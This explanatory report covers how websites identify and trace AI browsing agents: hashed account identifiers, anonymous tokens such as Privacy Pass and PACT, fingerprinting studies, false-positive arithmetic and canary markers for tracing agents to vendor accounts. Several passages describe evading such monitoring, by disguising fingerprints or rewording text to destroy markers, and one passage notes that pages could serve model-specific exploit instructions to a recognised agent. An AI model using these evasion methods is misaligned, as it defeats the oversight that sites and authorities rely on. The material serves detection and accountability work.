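A site can deal with a single abuser by using the Hashed User ID, which Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* documentation describes as an identifier that Cloudflare computes from the credentials a site's users provide. A hash is a function that turns any text into a string of fixed length and is impractical to run backwards. The same username always produces the same string within one zone, Cloudflare's term for a domain that a customer manages. Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself.

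A fraud analyst at the shop can therefore see that one account signed in from several countries in a day, and block it. AiSeek reports that login records now also name any personal agent that submitted the login, and that each account's page lists the agents that have acted for it. An unfamiliar agent on an old account may mean the account was stolen. The analyst can write a rule against that account's identifier without affecting the agent service's other users. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) introduced a dashboard for this kind of investigation, on the grounds that fraudsters increasingly use AI to get past checks that examine each request separately.

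Whether the identifier allows tracking across sites depends on who compares which data. Suppose the woman signs in as anna@mail.example at the kettle shop and at a bookshop, and both use Cloudflare. A simple way to build such an identifier is to hash the username together with a secret key that differs for each site, which might produce 7c1e… at the kettle shop and e09a… at the bookshop.

| Who tries to connect the two accounts | Result |
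|---|---|
| A thief with both shops' security logs, which contain only the hashed identifiers | Fails, because the two strings have no visible connection |
| The same thief, if the identifiers were plain hashes with no secret key | Succeeds by hashing a list of known e-mail addresses and looking for matches |
| The two shops, if they compare customer lists | Succeed, because both have her e-mail address and do not need the identifier |
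| One company that runs both shops under a single domain | Succeeds, because one zone gives one string |
| Cloudflare | Could succeed, because both logins pass through its network. Its promise not to keep usernames is the protection here |

The identifier hides the customer's identity from people who read the logs, but not from the shop, which already had her e-mail address. A contractor can therefore investigate fraud without handling names, but the identifier doesn't help with visitors who never sign in.

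The man collecting vouchers gets a new identifier with every account he opens. Lee responds that an attacker can easily change network addresses but has more trouble creating new, credible accounts. Cloudflare also combines the identifier with checks for throwaway e-mail addresses. An agent that can fill in forms all night probably makes such accounts easier to create.

Someone other than the owner may also be using an account. Lee cites an earlier Cloudflare finding that 41% of logins across its network used leaked credentials. That figure includes rightful owners who never changed an old password, but a stranger could enter those accounts too. If a thief's agent gets into the woman's account, a rule against her identifier also locks her out, unless the shop limits the rule to the thief's agent. The feature is opt-in, and Cloudflare offers it in early access to large customers that buy its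 bot management, so a small kettle shop is unlikely to have it.

The identifier's stability also lets a site compile a long history of one customer. By contrast, Cloudflare explained in 2024 that Turnstile, its alternative to CAPTCHA puzzles, gives a visitor a different "ephemeral" identifier on each Cloudflare customer's site and changes it often, so nobody can use it to follow a visitor for days. A site could use such an identifier to detect a burst of sign-ups from one machine, but not to enforce a lasting ban.

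### A label from the agent service

An agent service already knows its users as account holders, so it could help sites where they have no login. It could compute a different label for each user at each site and include the label in its signed requests. The kettle shop would then see that one customer of the service had opened thirty accounts, and could block that customer without learning a name. Other shops would see different labels for the same customer and could not match them. To report fraud, the shop could send the label to the service, which could find the account and either decide whether to disclose the account holder or wait for a court to decide.

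This would help a victim most, because it keeps a way to reach the operator without giving every site the operator's name. The draft signature standard doesn't provide it. A site would also have to trust the service not to give one of its valued customers a new label after a ban, and to stop people from opening new accounts to get new labels.

Flanagan (2026), who followed the discussions at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards have often been imprecise about whether an identifier belongs to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. An agent can also create a subagent to do part of a task, and if the subagent runs on another company's service, the first service's label would have to be passed along with it. Flanagan adds that a site can check that an agent has authority to do something without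 knowing who granted it.

A permanent label for each reader would let a newspaper track readers more reliably than a cookie does. A reader can delete a cookie, but the service would send the label again with the next request. The newspaper could compile a reading history for someone who had never signed in, and attach a name to all of it if that person later subscribed.

### Tokens that nobody can trace

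Anonymous credentials avoid that history because the site never sees a lasting label. The most widely used kind is the Privacy Pass token, which lets visitors prove they have passed some check without revealing who they are. Cloudflare has accepted such tokens since 2019 and handles billions a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide a person's network address.

Four parties take part. The client is the visitor's software, and the origin is the site. The attester checks the client, for example by setting a puzzle, and the issuer signs tokens for clients that the attester approves.

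1. The site asks the client for a token from an issuer that the site trusts.
2. The client passes the attester's check.
3. The client picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs the disguised number.
4. The client removes the disguise. What remains is a valid signature on the original number, and the client shows both to the site.
5. The site checks the signature, and notes the number so that nobody can use it twice.

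One version of the system uses RSA signatures, which have a property that makes the disguise in step 3 work. In a toy example, the issuer publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. It signs a number by raising that number to the power 27 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 55. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and again taking the remainder after dividing by 55, which should give back the original number.

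If the client's random number is 8 and its disguise is 2, the client multiplies 8 by 2³ to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 9, and sends 9 to the issuer. The issuer signs it and returns 4. The client divides 4 by its disguise and gets 2, which is a correct signature on 8 because 2³ = 8. The site receives the pair 8 and 2, but the issuer has seen only 9 and 4.

The issuer cannot later link the 9 to this visitor. If the random number had been 7 and the disguise 8, the client would also have sent 9, since 7 × 8³ = 3,584 leaves the same remainder. Every other possible token also has a disguise that produces 9, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the link. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and real tokens include further protections against forgery.

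This protection holds even if the issuer and the site are the same company. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* contrasts it with cookies, which follow a person between sessions. But Cloudflare acknowledges that network addresses, other cookies, account details and timing can still reveal the connection. If an issuer signs only one token in a given minute and a site receives one a second later, timing alone is enough to match them. Logging in at the kettle shop also identifies the user to that shop.

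### Limiting someone without a name

To limit abuse, an issuer can give each client a fixed number of tokens, say 100 a day, and a site can require one for each page and several for a new account. A client that makes too many requests runs out of tokens without the site learning who it is. However, the issuer cannot withdraw tokens it has already handed out, so a client that behaves badly in its first two sessions can still use the rest.

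Cloudflare is helping to develop two designs that would improve on this. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, a client visits the issuer once to get a credential, which it can then present a set number of times in each context, for example for ten sign-ups a month at the kettle shop. Each presentation includes a tag computed from the client's secret, the context and a counter, plus a proof that the counter is between one and ten. An eleventh presentation would have to repeat a tag, which the shop would notice. Different shops can't tell from their tags whether they share a client.

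Anonymous Credit Tokens work more like a balance that only the client can see. The client spends some credits, proves that it had enough, and receives a new token for the remainder. A site that issues the credits can return them to visitors who behave well and withhold them from the rest. A client could therefore prove a good history with a service without revealing which user it is.

In all these schemes, the penalty is loss of access. That suits a site that wants fewer fake accounts or less scraping. If a user signs up with an anonymous token and then defames someone in a review, the token won't help the victim identify the user, because no company has a record connecting the token to the user. The victim would have to rely on other traces, such as the signature of the user's agent service.

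### The PACT project

Privacy Pass does not specify who should vouch for people. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla Firefox, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, reports that Shopify is also involved and that the group plans to submit the protocol for standardisation. A site that has an established relationship with a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other sites. PACT aims to separate legitimate people and authorised agents from abusive traffic without puzzles, forced logins or tracking cookies.

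For example, a shop where the woman has bought things for years could give her browser a token, and the kettle shop would learn only that a site it trusts had vouched for its visitor.

The issuer's name might reveal something about the user. A token from a clinic's patient portal would show that the visitor was probably a patient there, so large issuers whose users have little in common would protect privacy better.

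A hosted agent's browser runs in a data centre, but the tokens would be in the browser at home. The woman would have to pass some on to her agent service, or the service would have to obtain its own. If people can hand tokens to an agent, they can also sell them, and the issuer couldn't tell which of its users had sold the ones used in an attack. It could only limit how many each account receives. PACT would therefore make abuse more expensive, as long as established accounts cost more than the abuser hopes to gain.

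### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare argues that these designs face a trilemma, in which a system for governing access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return with a new account. "Log in with" buttons make visitors accountable, but they require an account and reveal activity to a third party. Anonymity with accountability would probably need central rules and enforcement, and Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that provides both for the same party. The closest precedent it cites is the certificate system that websites use to prove their identity, where companies that issue certificates carelessly face consequences, but nothing comparable exists for visitors.

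A ban works only if the banned person can't easily get a new identity. Somebody has to make new identities hard to get, for instance by checking devices, phone numbers or payment cards, which gives them power over who gets in. If anyone can issue tokens, abusers can issue their own, just as they can sign requests from throwaway domains.

Anonymity tends to concentrate that power further. Cloudflare concedes that new issuers have trouble establishing themselves, because sites have no way to report back on how good an issuer's tokens were. A shop will therefore tend to accept the few issuers it has heard of, and PACT could end up depending on a handful of issuers even if it has thousands.

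Still, the trilemma describes existing systems and doesn't prove that others are impossible. "Log in with" is a doubtful example of decentralisation, since most people choose among a few large providers. A site could ask for a refundable deposit through an anonymous payment system and keep the money after abuse. No central authority would vouch for the visitor, the site would learn no name, and the visitor would have something to lose, so the scheme would satisfy all three conditions up to the value of the deposit. However, it would shut out people who can't afford a deposit and wouldn't deter a criminal who expected to make more. The three properties also come in degrees, so a design can give up a little of each. Cloudflare itself wants a web that is private, open and accountable, and admits that it does not yet fully know how to build one.

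The conflict with anonymity is much stricter when a victim needs a person to sue or prosecute, because a user is not anonymous to anyone who can identify them. A label that only the agent service can decode limits that ability to one company. An anonymous token prevents anyone from identifying the user, so the victim cannot take legal action against them.

### The case against identifying users

An agent's requests can reveal much more than a browsing history. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked for a cheap flight that suited a medical condition and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The request reveals the person's purpose, their constraints and the decisions they were willing to hand over. Flanagan's other examples include people who need an agent because of a disability, people looking for affordable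 housing and people managing an illness.

Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let separate services combine one person's activities. A site can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user, but the information exchanged to establish trust might let it identify the user anyway. Labels that differ for each site reduce this danger as long as nobody adds an e-mail address. Software can add one by accident, as the fault in Claude Code did when it put users' e-mail addresses into web requests.

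Most people stand to lose the ability to read without giving a name. Cloudflare predicts that if present defences stop working, sites may require an account to see any content, which would end ad-funded articles that need no login. A worker who would otherwise use an agent to post about an employer's safety record might also keep quiet if the agent service can link the post to an account, even if the service has never disclosed a user's account.

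Police, opposing lawyers and a hostile government can ask the service for any such record, and a thief can steal it. *TAG Note explained* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, describes software's duties to the user it acts for as protection, honesty and loyalty. If these duties apply to an agent, a service should hand over a user's name only under a legal order or clear terms that the user accepted, and should delete records it no longer needs.

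Anonymous tokens answer most of these objections, but sites could use them in ways that exclude people. A system that can prove a visitor solved a puzzle can also prove that the visitor has an approved device. Cloudflare warns that requiring an approved device would exclude people with older devices, and that requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude users of less common platforms. Someone who has just bought a first computer, or whose government or employer blocks the accepted issuers, could have no way to get a token.

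Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access, increasingly requiring identity and turning away shared proxies, and that some people don't know their connection goes through one. When a site requests a token, users can see what it wants and their browser or assistant can refuse, whereas fingerprinting usually happens without their knowledge.

That is a good argument for replacing fingerprints with tokens, but nothing in the protocol makes a site stop fingerprinting once it accepts tokens. A shop could demand a token and still take a fingerprint, and Cloudflare sells tools for both. Cloudflare proposes a test for whether to continue, which is that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. If the only workable signal is a certificate from particular device makers, it says, "we should stop". PACT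 would pass only if someone with a home-made browser could get a token from an issuer that ordinary shops accept, and the protocol leaves the choice of issuers to the shops.

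## Can an agent that does not declare itself be recognised?

Signatures, labels and tokens help a site recognise only the agents that carry them. For other agents, the site has to rely on fingerprints, which it can collect without the visitor's cooperation. Several research groups tested fingerprints on AI agents in 2026. Most set up a website that recorded what each visitor's software sent and did, had agents, people and ordinary scripts use it, then trained a classifier (a program that learns categories from labelled examples) to tell them apart. Many of the scores were close to perfect, but the datasets were small and tidy.

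### What each layer reveals

| Layer | Person | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the encrypted connection | An ordinary browser's list of encryption methods | Often a programming library's list | Usually Chrome's list, because the agent controls a real browser |
| HTTP settings and headers | Complete and consistent | Few, or at odds with the opening | Mostly complete, with gaps or contradictions |
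| Request timing | Uneven | Fast and regular | Bursts, with pauses while the model chooses the next step |
| Mouse, scrolling and typing | Continuous and untidy | Often none | Jumps to the target; text that appears all at once or impossibly fast |

Many scripts can be recognised from how they open an encrypted connection. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent three conventional crawlers to their test site 30 times each, and their classifier recognised all three perfectly from the opening alone. It did poorly on the six agent systems they tested (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-use agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), all of which controlled Chrome or a closely related browser. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents looked nearly identical in this opening, and the classifier did not identify a single Gemini session correctly.

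Even a real difference in the opening may come from the machine rather than the agent. Four of the six systems put one encryption method first and two put another, probably because Chrome reorders its preferences when the processor has hardware for a particular method. An agent company that moved to different servers could therefore change this order without changing its software.

HTTP settings are values that a browser sends at the start of a connection, such as how urgently the server should treat each request. Browser Use gave its third request a weight of 220, while the other five systems gave theirs 256. The headers that follow also offer clues, because a real browser fills them in by fixed rules. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents always left out the header that states the user's preferred language. AutoGen usually named Microsoft's Edge browser in one header and a windowless version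 of Chrome in another. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers that explain what a request is for contained combinations no real browser would send, although the agent looked more like a person at first glance.

An agent's timing differs because it usually has to send a page or screenshot to its model and wait for the answer before it can act. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), an experiment on a copy of a shopping site, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.59 for people and 0.40 for scripts. Total visit time was less informative, at about 44 seconds for agents and 39 for people. Akamai, which sells bot detection, found gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse events. Timing alone is still a weak way to recognise people, and Kang and colleagues' classifier had more trouble recognising them by timing than it did any agent or crawler.

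In the last layer, the page runs a small program that records mouse movements, scrolling and keystrokes. A person moving a mouse produces a continuous stream of positions, with curves and small corrections. An agent's software typically issues a command to click at a point, so the pointer arrives in a single jump. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports these jumps in all seven agents tested. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent placed its pointer only at multiples of a quarter of a pixel.

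Typing differed even more from one agent to the next. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet pasted their text. Browser Use, Skyvern and Meta's Manus sent keystrokes 1 to 10 milliseconds apart, whereas people typed far more slowly and irregularly and often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the final 20 characters, which Wang and colleagues confirmed in its source code. How an agent scrolls probably depends on how it reads the page. Some agents jumped straight to the target element, which suggests they were reading the page's code. Others moved down in short bursts, as an agent that looks at screenshots would have to.

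Most of the signal seems to come from the software that carries out an AI model's decisions, rather than from how the model thinks. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected the pauses for reasoning to give agents away, but detection did not get worse when they removed the features that measured those pauses. Their agent acted through Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, which does not produce the stream of pointer and wheel movements that a physical device does. HUMAN Security reports that every agent it analysed used Playwright or one of two similar tools. This is no longer true of all agents, since Wang and colleagues found that Browser Use controls Chrome through its own interface.

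### What the studies measured

The studies mostly report accuracy (the share of sessions that the classifier labels correctly) or an F1 score. F1 combines the share of a category's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) is included here although the study did not record behaviour.

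| Study | Agents | People | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 6 systems, 30 sessions each | 30 | Accuracy of 77% from the encrypted opening, 82% from headers, 86% from timing and 100% from behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 sessions each | 56 students, 546 sessions | F1 of 0.82 from browser properties and above 0.99 from behaviour |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents among 12 tools, 1,383 visits in all | The researchers, on two computers | Accuracy of 45% from the encrypted opening, 60% from network addresses, 93% from browser properties and 99.3% from all three |
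| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude only, 1,025 sessions | More than 14,000 recorded puzzle-solving sessions | Found every agent session once the classifier had a category for agents |
| *Proof-of-Agentness* | 216 visits | 12 people, 72 visits | Labelled all 24 human test visits correctly; mistakes only between scripts and agents |

The 100% that Kang and colleagues reported depends partly on how they ran the test. Their classifier's behavioural data included which pages a visitor opened, and the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. A real site has no fixed list of pages for visitors to open. The researchers also had all 30 people use the same laptop, to keep participants' network addresses out of the logs, so the connection features may have identified the laptop. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to a particular machine,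 the F1 score for recognising people from the opening of the encrypted connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the behavioural result did not change.

A site that wants to act during a visit has less data. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 score just above 0.6 across people, agents and crawlers, which is far better than guessing among ten categories but too unreliable for turning visitors away. The connection and headers supply most of the information at first, and behaviour becomes useful only as the visitor moves around the site. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the score levelled off after about a minute with all features and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes a product that collects behaviour throughout a session because modern automation can look legitimate in short bursts.

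Older detectors that sort visitors only into people and bots do worse. Choudhary and colleagues trained four of them without any agent sessions, and three classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, apparently because the agents happened to lack scroll events and other traces it had learned to associate with people. Wang and colleagues also turned on the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, which blocked only one of their seven agents, Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it had declared itself. This test of the free plan is weak evidence about the behavioural tools that Cloudflare sells to large customers.

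### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over

A classifier can choose only from the categories it learned. Wang and colleagues' classifier learned eight, one for each of seven agents and one for people, so it would label any other agent as one of those seven or as human. On the open internet, new agents appear constantly and many companies build their own. The researchers can add a new agent by collecting sessions from it, but they first have to know that it exists and be able to run it.

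Classifiers can also rely on features of the test setup that don't distinguish the agents. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's browser extension all had the same browser fingerprint on a Mac. Wang and colleagues had tested Atlas only on Macs, so that fingerprint appeared most often with Atlas, and the classifier labelled the other two agents as Atlas whenever they had it.

Performance also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on two of their three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised it to above 0.93. That score may overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the same machines appeared in training and testing, while a real shop would get visits from thousands of machines that the classifier was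 not trained on.

Agent software changes within weeks. Over four weeks, Fayolle and colleagues saw Browser Use run ten versions of its browser. They could recognise ChatGPT Agent from the opening of its encrypted connections alone, because it offered an unusually long list of encryption methods. Kang and colleagues tested a ChatGPT agent with a newer model and found its opening almost the same as Claude's and Gemini's. The two groups may have used different products, but a rule written for the earlier agent would have missed the later one. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect its performance to decline.

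Other traits last longer. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues independently found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual combination for a home computer. Hosted agents tend to have such traits because the company behind them runs many copies of one set-up.

An agent in a user's own browser is harder to recognise than a hosted one because it shares the user's address, fonts, screen size and way of opening encrypted connections. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier separated the hosted agents perfectly using only network addresses and the opening of encrypted connections, but it confused the local ones with each other and with people. To distinguish them, it needed properties that a page's script reads from the browser, which the researchers tested on only two Linux computers. Behavioural signals ought to help most with local agents,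 though a user may type half a form and leave the agent to finish it, a case none of the five studies tested. Operators can also disguise many of these signals to look human, although Fayolle and colleagues found that attempts at concealment often introduced new inconsistencies.

### How many of the flagged visitors would be people?

Suppose the kettle shop's site receives a million sessions, 2% of them from agents and the rest from people. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

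| | Sessions | Flagged as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| People | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 |

About a third of the visitors the detector flags are people, even though it correctly classifies 99% of people. People outnumber agents 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

The rates in this example are invented, but they are close to what sellers advertise. cside, a web security company, reports that its mouse-movement model caught 98.2% of plain Playwright sessions in its own controlled tests and wrongly flagged under 1% of people. A catch rate of 98.2% would add only 640 correct flags to the table. The error rate among people matters much more. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports a rate of 2.58% on human sessions from Wang and colleagues' data. At that rate the shop would wrongly flag about 25,300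 people, more than the number of agents it caught. The problem also gets worse when agents are rarer. If they made up 0.2% of sessions and the detector still wrongly flagged 1% of people, 84% of flagged visitors would be people.

For only one flag in 100 to be wrong, the detector could mistakenly flag no more than about one person in 5,000. The academic studies tested far too few people to measure a rate that low. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of people would still have about a three in four chance of making no mistakes in a test on 30 people. *Proof-of-Agentness* had a perfect score on human visits, but it tested only 24 visits by four people.

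The mistakes also affect some people more than others. Agents produce too few events for older methods, so Akamai trained its model on short sequences of mouse events, roughly as a language model learns from sequences of words. It tended to wrongly flag people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai expects better training to reduce these errors, but a short visit will always contain little evidence. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* lists groups that its tests left out, including people who use phones, privacy extensions or assistive tools. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or screen reader moves the mouse very little, and a password manager fills in a field without a keystroke.

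A shop can reduce chance errors by waiting for several flags on the same account, but this won't help a customer whose software looks automated on every visit. How the shop responds to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. It can use flags to estimate its agent traffic, after correcting for the expected errors, or to ask for confirmation before a large order. It should not cancel an order or accuse a customer of fraud because of a flag alone.

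Checking everyone also reduces privacy, because a site must record how all its visitors move and type to find the few agents, and those records can identify people. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on 150,000 users, who lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. A customer who blocks the recording script protects their privacy but makes it harder for the site to tell that they are human.

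### The same software, thousands of operators

A fingerprint identifies the software at best, and many people use the same software. Wang and colleagues put the number of users of Claude's browser extension at 6 million. If the kettle shop correctly attributes a fraudulent order to that extension, the operator could still be any of those 6 million people. Browser Use is open-source, so a match may not lead to any company.

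Identifying the software is more useful when only one company runs it. Manus runs in its maker's cloud, so if the shop correctly recognises a session as Manus, it can tell which company holds the user's account. HUMAN Security found that Genspark, another hosted agent, added its own toolbar to every page it opened, and that Manus's browser contained a helper program that pages could detect. Such marks are stronger evidence than a statistical resemblance, but they last only until the company changes its product, and anyone who knows about them could copy them.

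A fingerprint might also identify the AI model making the decisions, which could tell a victim which model vendor to ask about the account behind it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same agent software. Their classifier recognised individual models with F1 scores of up to 0.96, relying mainly on timing, such as how long a model paused and how much the pauses varied. Choudhary and colleagues did not need timing to separate agents from people, but it matters when agents use the same software and only the model differs.

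When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched to different agent software, the scores fell almost to chance. A classifier trained on both kinds of software recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81, so an investigator would need sample sessions for each combination of model and software. The method is also slow, with an average F1 score of 0.27 after ten actions and 0.72 after a hundred. It was poor at noticing that a model was not on its list. It recognised Seed-2.0-Lite best when it had seen samples, but without them it did worse than chance at flagging that model as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks. Hugging Face would have faced this difficulty in July with OpenAI's unreleased research model. Many of the 14 models are also open-weight, so there may be no vendor account to find.

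Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a danger to users. A malicious page that recognises the model behind an agent could show it instructions designed to exploit that model's known weaknesses, while showing every other visitor a harmless page. The same technique can also help honest shops investigate their visitors.

Mouse and typing evidence exists only where the visitor loads a page and runs its script. An agent that sends requests straight to a server leaves only connection details and request headers, and an attacker inside a company's systems, as at Hugging Face, leaves mostly commands. In those cases a fingerprint is more useful for linking events than for identifying the operator, as GreyNoise found with the false crawler names. The rarer the fingerprint, the stronger the link, so the default set-up of a popular agent provides only a weak one. If other records later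 lead to a suspect's account or machine, a fingerprint saved in the victim's logs can support the match or rule it out.

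## Can a planted marker trace an agent to a vendor's customer account?

A fingerprint doesn't reveal which of a model vendor's customer accounts an agent uses. The vendor's logs record the account. They also hold the pages and messages the agent has just read, because the agent has to send them to the model. But the vendor can't tell which of the many calls it receives led to a fraudulent order at one shop, and the shop can't see the calls.

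*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to a vendor's customer account. Someone plants a canary (a distinctive marker) in content the agent is about to read, and vendors then search their logs for it. Security teams have long used decoy documents similarly to catch intruders. The method doesn't require the operator's cooperation or advance registration of agents.

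### From a chat message to an account

Suppose an agent keeps writing to the kettle shop's support chat to demand refunds for kettles that nobody bought. The search for its operator would go as follows:

1. The shop reports the agent to an authority, meaning an organisation whose requests the vendors have agreed to accept. It could be the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company.
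2. The authority has the shop include a made-up reference, such as KQ-7731-XV4, in its next reply to the agent.
3. The authority records when the agent received the reply, say 14:03:10, and allows a minute on either side for queues and inaccurate clocks.
4. It sends the reference and the time window to every vendor that takes part, because nobody knows which model the agent uses.
5. Each vendor searches the text that its customers' sessions sent to its models in those two minutes. A session is the series of calls an agent makes for one task.
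6. A vendor that finds a match reviews it. It can warn the customer, suspend the account, or pass the match to the authority for an investigation.

Planting a marker is easy when the agent is dealing with a shop, because the agent reads whatever the shop sends it. If an agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next, for example to the next person on a company's staff list, and plant markers there in advance. An alarm records when the agent reads one. If the guess is wrong, the search for the marker finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

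A marker does not always have to be planted. Chocron and colleagues count any long string the agent has read as a usable marker if no other session in the time window contains it. A shop that printed a new random code on every page and logged it would have a marker for every visit, including one that turned out to matter only a week later. In July, Hugging Face's stolen credentials could also have served as markers.

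Chocron and colleagues argue that the signal has to travel into the agent, because a watermark in a model's output would identify only the model. This seems too strict, since a vendor that stores its models' output could search it for the wording of a defamatory review without any marker. Planted markers are more useful when the operator edits the agent's text, or when the agent only clicks and fills in forms and so writes nothing distinctive.

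### Exact text and meaning

The shop's reference code is an exact-text marker, which the vendor finds by searching for the same characters. A long random code practically never turns up by chance, so one code is enough. In tests where no one tried to evade detection, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations and in website hacking exercises.

Other agents may lose the code before it reaches the model. Their software often strips a page down to its main text, a voice agent can mishear a code, and a long-running agent may replace older messages with summaries. The marker's position affects whether it survives. When a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking code, 90% of 32 markers in file names got through, but only 24% of 45 in the page's hidden metadata. These percentages are rough because the samples are small.

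An operator trying to avoid identification can reword all incoming text, which destroys exact markers. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use markers of meaning, which should survive rewording. In a conversation, the marker might be a tone, a topic or a habit of speech. On a web page, it might be the type of site, such as a charity campaign, a wholesaler's catalogue or a library archive. The vendor finds these markers with a classifier that scores each session for each one.

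A single property is too common to identify anyone, so the authority draws several at random from a prepared list and keeps the draw secret. The list for web pages had 28 properties, enough for 98,280 possible sets of five. The vendor counts a session as a match if it finds enough of the set, such as four of the five. The operator may know the whole list but not which five properties to remove, and removing everything on the list should damage content that the agent needs for its task.

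### How often the search found the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested markers of meaning in three settings. The messaging test used 200,000 invented conversations in which an AI model rewrote some of the human side's messages to add the markers. The web test used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the cyber test, an agent tried to solve 15 hacking exercises on websites built for the purpose. Every row below uses five planted properties.

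| Setting | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting did little to disguise web pages, because a page's purpose shows in its menus, headings and text. Messages are much shorter, and in the messaging test an operator who knew the list of properties escaped the search about four times out of five. This is a serious weakness, because chat and phone scams are among the cases where an authority can most easily plant a marker.

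Planting more properties makes marked sessions easier to find, and rewriting messages to evade the search can make the agent less effective. With nine properties in a conversation, the search still found 84.7% of the marked sessions after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also doubled the messages' length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which a scammer would need. In the hacking exercises, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six planted properties. These rates are noisy, though. Without any rewriting, the success rate on marked sites ranged from 21% to 50%, compared with 46% on unmarked sites.

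An operator could instead discard everything that contains too many of the listed properties. At the stricter settings Chocron and colleagues chose for this test, their simulated operator would have discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions. Few scammers would accept losing that many conversations, but a scraper might accept losing that many pages if it had plenty of others to collect.

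The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises are probably somewhat too high. The marked examples in both were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare examples of equal length. The last row also depends on only 28 marked and 150 unmarked sessions, and the researchers set the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed.

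### How many innocent sessions match

Suppose each of the five properties occurs by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an unrelated session has all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The probability that it has exactly four is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, because any of the five can be the missing one. The probability that it has at least four is the sum, 0.00046.

If 10,000 sessions are active in the time window, about five innocent ones will match under the four-out-of-five rule. Requiring all five reduces this to 0.1, or one false candidate in every ten searches. The measured rates for web pages are far higher:

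| Rule | Innocent sessions that match | False candidates among 10,000 | Marked pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5, if independent at 10% each | 0.046% | 4.6 | – |
| 5 of 5, if independent at 10% each | 0.001% | 0.1 | – |
| 4 of 5, measured | 10.6% | 1,060 | 96.9% |
| 5 of 5, measured | 2.0% | 200 | 86.3% |
| 6 of 7, measured | 0.23% | 23 | 76.7% |

One reason is that the properties aren't independent. A page that looks like an online shop, for example, is also likely to have many menus and a photo gallery. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of each property doesn't determine how often they occur in combination. The classifier can also report properties more than 10% of the time. In the hacking exercises, it found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session, or an average rate of 22.5% per property. At that rate, independence would predict that 1.1%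 of innocent sessions match four out of five properties, but 3.6% did.

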